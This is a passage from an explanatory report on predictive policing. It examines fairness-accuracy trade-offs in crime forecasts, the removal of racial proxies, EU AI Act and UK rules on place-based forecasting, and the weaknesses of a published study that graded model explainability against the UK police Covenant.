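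Part of that drop in accuracy may not be real. PAI measures accuracy against recorded crime, so if biased policing has inflated the records in minority areas, a model scores lower if its predictions depart from them. But if more people in those areas really are victims, the fairness penalty takes patrols away from them. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and leave the choice to people who know the city. The penalty would not help much in Bogotá, because it equalises patrols between racial groups, while the errors there follow reporting rates.

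They tested only χ = 0 and χ = 100 million, so a smaller penalty might achieve much of the fairness with less loss of accuracy. Their unpenalised model also used population counts by race, so its disparities may differ from those of PredPol's usual equation, which uses no data on residents.

A department can instead leave the forecast alone and limit inequality when it assigns patrols. In *New preprint* (2018), Wheeler gives a hypothetical example in which full equality with the residential population reduces the crimes captured from 30 to 17. Wheeler expects similarly large reductions in many places, and suggests that departments promise only that the forecasts will not worsen their existing racial disparities. Adjusting patrol assignments is easier to inspect than adding a penalty in training, which mixes the estimate of risk with the decision about fairness. Residents can compare the original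 ranking with the final patrol plan and see how much less recorded crime the plan captures.

Semsar and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and racial fairness in Baltimore, and take this as a sign that making forecasts fairer does not always make them less accurate. The two results are compatible, because one method can be both fairer and more accurate than another and still lose accuracy when someone forces it towards equal patrols.

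### Visible proxies and invisible crimes

A proxy is an input that carries information about something else. Income, for example, can be a proxy for race. In *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024) tried to remove racial proxies from ResourceRouter, SoundThinking's patrol software. Two of the five authors worked for SoundThinking. The software uses boosted trees with about 150 inputs, so nobody can find the proxies by reading the model.

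Their program measured how much each input contributed to the forecast and how strongly it correlated with race. It removed inputs that were high on both, retrained the model and checked again, because removing one input often made related ones more important. It stopped when no input exceeded the limit, after five rounds, or when AUC had fallen by more than 10 percent. The inputs it removed most often were poverty, the share of rented homes and household income. In tests on four police agencies, AUC did not change significantly.

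That result may be less encouraging than it sounds. Einarsson and colleagues explain that the model stayed accurate because its inputs overlap, so the remaining ones could replace those removed. They concede that the software might therefore still send patrols to the same places. AUC cannot show whether it would, since AUC would also barely change if the ranking stayed nearly the same. Comparing the racial make-up of the flagged cells before and after the inputs were removed would have been a more direct test.

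Anyone can quickly find the obvious proxies for race in a short model. A resident of Newark could ask the city to delete the scorecard's line for single householders, and recalculate the list to see which streets drop off it. Less obvious inputs, such as car repair shops, may also be correlated with race, and someone has to check them against census data. But eight inputs take much less checking than 150, and fewer of the remaining inputs are likely to duplicate the deleted one.

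Under-recording is different because it has no line to delete. Take a model with one input:

expected burglaries next year = 0.9 × burglaries reported this year

If residents report half of the burglaries on one street and a fifth on another, the 0.9 may still be accurate for both streets, because next year's reports will probably be uneven in the same way. The forecast would then pass a test against next year's records.

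Patterns in crime records can suggest where crimes may be going unreported. In *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026) divided Mexico City into 1,058 areas and used 1.8 million crime records to match areas with similar timing and types of crime. They then looked for areas whose pattern of reports differed from that of their closest matches. An unusual area might have many unreported crimes, or it might just have a stadium or a different mix of shops. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues say that telling these explanations apart requires evidence from outside the records, such as a victim survey. Their method could still help a city decide where to survey first, provided the survey asks victims where the crime happened as well as where they live.

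## European and British rules on forecasting crime

PredPol did not have to use the more even version of its algorithm because American law set few rules for crime forecasts, apart from bans in a few cities. The European Union has had a binding law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, since 2024. Britain relies mainly on principles that its police chiefs have endorsed. Neither requires forecasts of where crime will happen to come from an interpretable model.

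### A ban on scoring people

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act prohibits using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling that person or assessing their personality. The ban would cover a tool that rated a man as a likely burglar because of his age, address and debts, but not one that helped detectives assess facts already linking him to a burglary.

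Police in several EU countries forecast crime, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Act bans some predictions about people, but the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list place-based predictions as outside the ban. The law firm Freshfields notes one exception, for systems that use location data to profile a person. Police in Ghent could therefore rank every grid square in the city by burglary risk, but they could not label a resident a likely burglar merely for living in a high-risk square.

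The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding. A court could therefore read the ban more broadly, but the article covers only risk assessments of "natural persons", which leaves little room to include squares on a map. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no regulator had announced any action under Article 5.

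Computer Weekly's *EU lawmakers propose limited ban on predictive policing systems* reports that an early draft of the ban, from the European Parliament's lead negotiators, covered predictions about people but not places. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, welcomed the draft but objected that systems which profile neighbourhoods can also increase discrimination. The Markup's finding that PredPol predicted crime more often in Black and Latino areas partly supports her objection. However, a ban on all place forecasts would have been hard to word, because an analyst's list of the corners with the most crime last year is also a forecast.

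A model that scores places can also use data about people. The Dutch system CAS scored grid squares partly by the known suspects living nearby. The ban does not seem to cover such a system, even though one resident's police record could bring more patrols to the whole street.

### High-risk duties and their dates

The Act places heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk, most of which Annex III lists by use. The law enforcement entries cover tools that assess a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim, lie detectors, tools that judge the reliability of evidence, and profiling during investigations. None mentions forecasts of places, so an ordinary burglary map is probably not high-risk. Systems like CAS are a less clear case, because the entry on offending includes assessing the past criminal behaviour of "groups", and a lawyer could argue that counting the suspects around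 a square is such an assessment.

If a place forecast did count as high-risk, several of the duties would suit it. The developer would have to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and check them for bias. Oakland's drug arrest data would have difficulty meeting these requirements. If the system kept learning after its release, the developer would also have to limit the risk that biased outputs shape later inputs, the feedback loop that Ensign and colleagues modelled. The developer would have to write technical documentation and build in automatic logging, and the police would have to assign trained staff who could overrule the system.

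These duties still would not require a model small enough for a person to read. The developer must make the system transparent enough for the police to interpret its output, and the people overseeing it may rely on the available interpretation tools. Boosted trees with a SHAP summary could therefore meet the duties. In Ghent, SHAP and LIME often gave different reasons for the same forecast, and the Act has no rule for which explanation an officer should believe.

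Residents would get less information about a forecast than the police would. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an authority uses a high-risk system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Sending an extra patrol car to a street is hardly a decision about any one resident, so residents would have a weak claim to an explanation. Someone whom the patrol stops and searches would have a stronger claim, but would still have to show that the stop was based on the forecast.

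These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for Annex III systems and notes a grace period for some older systems.

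Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This would help most with tools that score individuals, because an auditor of place forecasts can often use census figures for each area, as The Markup did, without knowing anyone's ethnicity.

### The Covenant and the missing records

The AI Act does not bind police in England and Wales. Their main document on AI is the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* (2023), which every member of the council endorsed on 28 September 2023. Police and their suppliers must give "due regard" to its principles, so they must consider the principles but can depart from them. According to UKAuthority's *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI*, the six principles are that AI should be lawful, transparent, explainable,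 responsible, accountable and robust. Chief constables and elected police commissioners are responsible for upholding them, with help from ethics committees and independent scrutiny. Under guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, that scrutiny is advisory and the chief constable makes the decision.

The College of Policing also tells forces to record the trade-offs they make when choosing a model, and gives the example that "increased accuracy often means decreased explicability". That is a poor starting point for forecasting where crime will happen, because short regressions lost little or no accuracy in Portland and Newark. A force that treated the example as a rule might never test a short model.

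Outsiders can question such choices only if they know which tools a force uses. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template in which public bodies describe an algorithm, its data and the human oversight of it. It is mandatory for central government departments, as Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) explains, but not for the police. In its professional guidance, the college expects forces to complete a record for each relevant tool, but they have no legal duty to do so.

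Very few police forces had published records of their algorithms in the public register when someone asked for a list under freedom of information law. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) named two police records, a tool called DARAT from Hampshire and Thames Valley and an analysis of sexual convictions from the West Midlands. Neither appears to forecast where crime will happen, so the register apparently contained no such forecasts in September 2024. Yet Amnesty International UK's *19,403 people called on the UK to ban "crime predicting" technology* says that almost three-quarters of UK police forces use technology to try to predict crime. The two figures may rest on different definitions, since a force may not think of its hot spot map as an algorithm that needs a record.

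Baroness Doocey, a Liberal Democrat peer, tried to make Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) records compulsory for police during debates on the Crime and Policing Bill. Her amendment covered tools "from facial recognition to predictive mapping", according to Parallel Parliament's transcript of the January debate, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Katz replied for the government that ATRS records were too technical to inform the public and that compulsory disclosure might reveal police tactics.

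The first reason is weak. The government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), calls the standard "a clear and accessible means of communication". The second is stronger, because a burglar could use knowledge of tonight's patrol boxes. But a record like the one for CAS in the Dutch register lists the model and its inputs without revealing any forecast. *Exploring police perspectives on algorithmic transparency*, a study based on interviews with police, recommends exemptions for sensitive methods, enough staff to complete the records, and contracts that set out what suppliers must disclose. Such contracts would matter most for a closed product like PredPol.

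By March 2026 Katz had accepted that there was no complete national picture of police AI, but still rejected the ATRS as a way to provide one, according to Parallel Parliament. The government preferred a new registry, which Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* describes as a list of the AI that police use and the steps forces took to check its reliability. The body meant to run the registry opened on 10 June 2026, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026). A registry of reliability checks could be more useful than a published formula if it includes the results and compares each forecast with a plain count of past crimes.

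### How a random forest passed as explainable

The Covenant does not specify how explainable a model has to be. Judd, Tansell and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Crime Linkage*, tried to grade common methods against the Covenant. Their task was to decide whether the same offender had committed two past crimes, not to forecast where the next one would happen. The data were reports of romance fraud, in which an offender pretends to love the victim to get money.

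Only 61 of the reports had a known suspect. Judd and colleagues paired each of these with every other, which gave 1,830 pairs, and noted which of 51 features matched in each pair, such as whether the suspect sent photographs. About 5 percent of the pairs shared a suspect. The researchers trained each method on a random 80 percent of the pairs and tested it on the other 366, of which 18 shared a suspect.

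They took "explainable" to mean that a person can understand how the method reached its output and what the output means, and "transparent" to mean that outside experts can reproduce and test it. They graded each method as limited, moderate or adequate on both. The counts below follow from the published rates:

| Method | Explainable | Transparent | Links found (of 18) | False links | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
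| Regression, one input | Adequate | Adequate | 5 | 43 | 0.54 |
| Regression, six inputs | Adequate | Adequate | 2 | 38 | 0.41 |
| Penalised regression | Moderate | Adequate | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Random forest | Adequate | Adequate | 12 | 193 | 0.54 |
| XGBoost | Adequate | Moderate | 13 | 156 | 0.59 |
| Support vector machine with SHAP | Moderate | Moderate | 15 | 190 | 0.50 |

Strangely, Judd and colleagues graded penalised regression, the family that includes Newark's ten-part lasso, as less explainable than a random forest. They marked it down because its penalty biases the coefficients, so it cannot supply the usual p-values. That is a fair point about statistical uncertainty, but p-values don't help anyone follow how a forecast was calculated.

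Judd and colleagues rate the forest as adequate on a more generous argument. They concede that a forest is harder to interpret than a regression and that inspecting its trees can be slow and inaccurate, but they argue that a single tree is easy to read and that an analyst can pick or average out a "most-representative" one. A representative tree is a post-hoc explanation, so Rudin's objection to such summaries applies to it.

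Their case for XGBoost rests partly on the mistaken claim that it produces a single decision tree. They set it to run 300 rounds of boosting, each of which adds a tree.

These grades are the judgement of one research team, which included a member of the National Crime Agency, and no police body has adopted them. But they show how little the Covenant's wording rules out. If a random forest and a model with 300 boosted trees are both adequately explainable, a force could probably defend almost any crime forecasting model by providing a SHAP summary.

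Judd and colleagues recommend the support vector machine in the last row, which fits a boundary between linked and unlinked pairs. It flagged 205 of the 366 pairs and found 15 of the 18 true links. Flagging that many pairs at random would have found about ten. (The article's text gives 158 false links, but its table shows 190, which also fits the published rates.) The model's AUC is the same as that of random guessing. With only 18 true links, an AUC has a standard error of about 0.07, so none of the methods in the table is clearly better than guessing.

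Even the 15 is probably too favorable, because Judd and colleagues chose each method's settings by its results on the test pairs. The rules of Portland's contest made this impossible.

The estimated costs also favour the one-input regression over the recommended model. Judd and colleagues estimate that a missed link costs £1,690 and that investigating a false one costs £1,040, figures they admit are crude. The recommended model finds ten more links than the regression, worth £16,900, but it also raises 147 more false ones, which would cost £152,880 to investigate. Their projected saving of £11,830 does not include the cost of investigating false links.

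The accuracy figures do not measure how well models forecast places, for which there are usually more data and much stronger patterns. The SHAP summary is the more relevant warning. It lists the amount stolen and the suspect's sex as the most influential features, which an investigator could easily find convincing, but it does not show that the model ranks pairs no better than chance.

### The case for a ban and the case for crime maps

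Amnesty International UK published its report *Automated Racism* in February 2025. According to the organisation's campaign page, the report argues that predictive policing violates many rights and breaches Britain's obligations under national and international law, and that restricting rights in this way does not keep people safe. On this view, if the police have no right to treat people as suspects because of where they live, an accurate forecast from a model simple enough to read is as objectionable as one from a neural network.

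The Green MP Siân Berry proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would ban predictive policing. In Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ban on predictive policing*, she argues that such systems will always depend on flawed police data, however cleverly companies sell them. The Oakland simulations support this for drug offences, and Bogotá's uneven reporting supports it to a lesser degree for crimes with victims. Her argument also applies to patrols that an officer plans from memory or from last week's crime map, since both depend on the same records. A ban on forecasts would still allow these plans, which are harder to audit than forecasts.

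The government and police start from the duty to prevent crime. Alex Murray, who leads on AI for the police chiefs, told Police Oracle that prevention has been central to policing for hundreds of years, but that police do very little with AI to prevent crime. In August 2025 the government announced plans to have an AI crime map of England and Wales running by 2030, so that police could send officers to places where crime was likely. The government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet* says more generally that forces should test an algorithm thoroughly before using it and make clear who is accountable for the results. Katz added that surveys found strong public support for police use of AI, provided humans stay involved and oversight is rigorous.

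Neither side offers much evidence on whether forecasts prevent crime, which is unsurprising given the results in Shreveport and Los Angeles. Ministers have not presented forecasting as a success either. When a peer asked for examples of how police use AI, Katz (2026), in *Crime and Policing Bill*, listed transcription, redaction and the sorting of crime reports, with savings in officer hours, but did not include crime forecasting.

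The bill became law on 29 April 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, apparently without Berry's ban. Police still use predictive algorithms, according to *Demand Limits on Police AI* by Liberty, a civil liberties group. Liberty calls these algorithms discriminatory but asks for safeguards rather than an outright ban, including independent tests before use, binding rules on what data police may enter, and a regulator. The government has since moved towards the last of these. On 4 November 2026 it announced an independent watchdog for police use of "current and future technologies", in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The announcement is mainly about facial recognition, and it is unclear whether the watchdog will examine crime maps.

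### A drug forecast under these rules

If a police force in the EU forecast drug offences from its own arrest records, using the equation that Lum and Isaac applied to Oakland, the ban would not apply because the forecast scores map squares rather than people. The rules on representative data and feedback loops would address the problem, but they probably would not apply either, and certainly not before December 2027.

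In Britain, the regression equation would meet the Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing. It is short, published and easy for outsiders to test, which makes it more explainable than a random forest that already meets the Covenant. If the force chose to complete a record under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), residents could read there about the arrest records.

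The Equality Act 2010 would be a more serious obstacle, because it is binding and concerns how the police treat people, whatever model they use. Katz told the Lords that forces must assess the risk of discrimination, monitor how a tool performs for groups the Act protects, and withdraw it if it cannot meet the standard. A force could make these checks on the Oakland forecast only if it had patrol and stop records, and an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police.

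Katz also said that the government was "not comfortable with black box systems being used in policing". He said a force must either make up for a system's inherent opacity with rigorous testing, performance monitoring and strong human review, or not use the system. The Oakland equation is not opaque, so this condition would not apply to it, but it would still need the same testing and monitoring.
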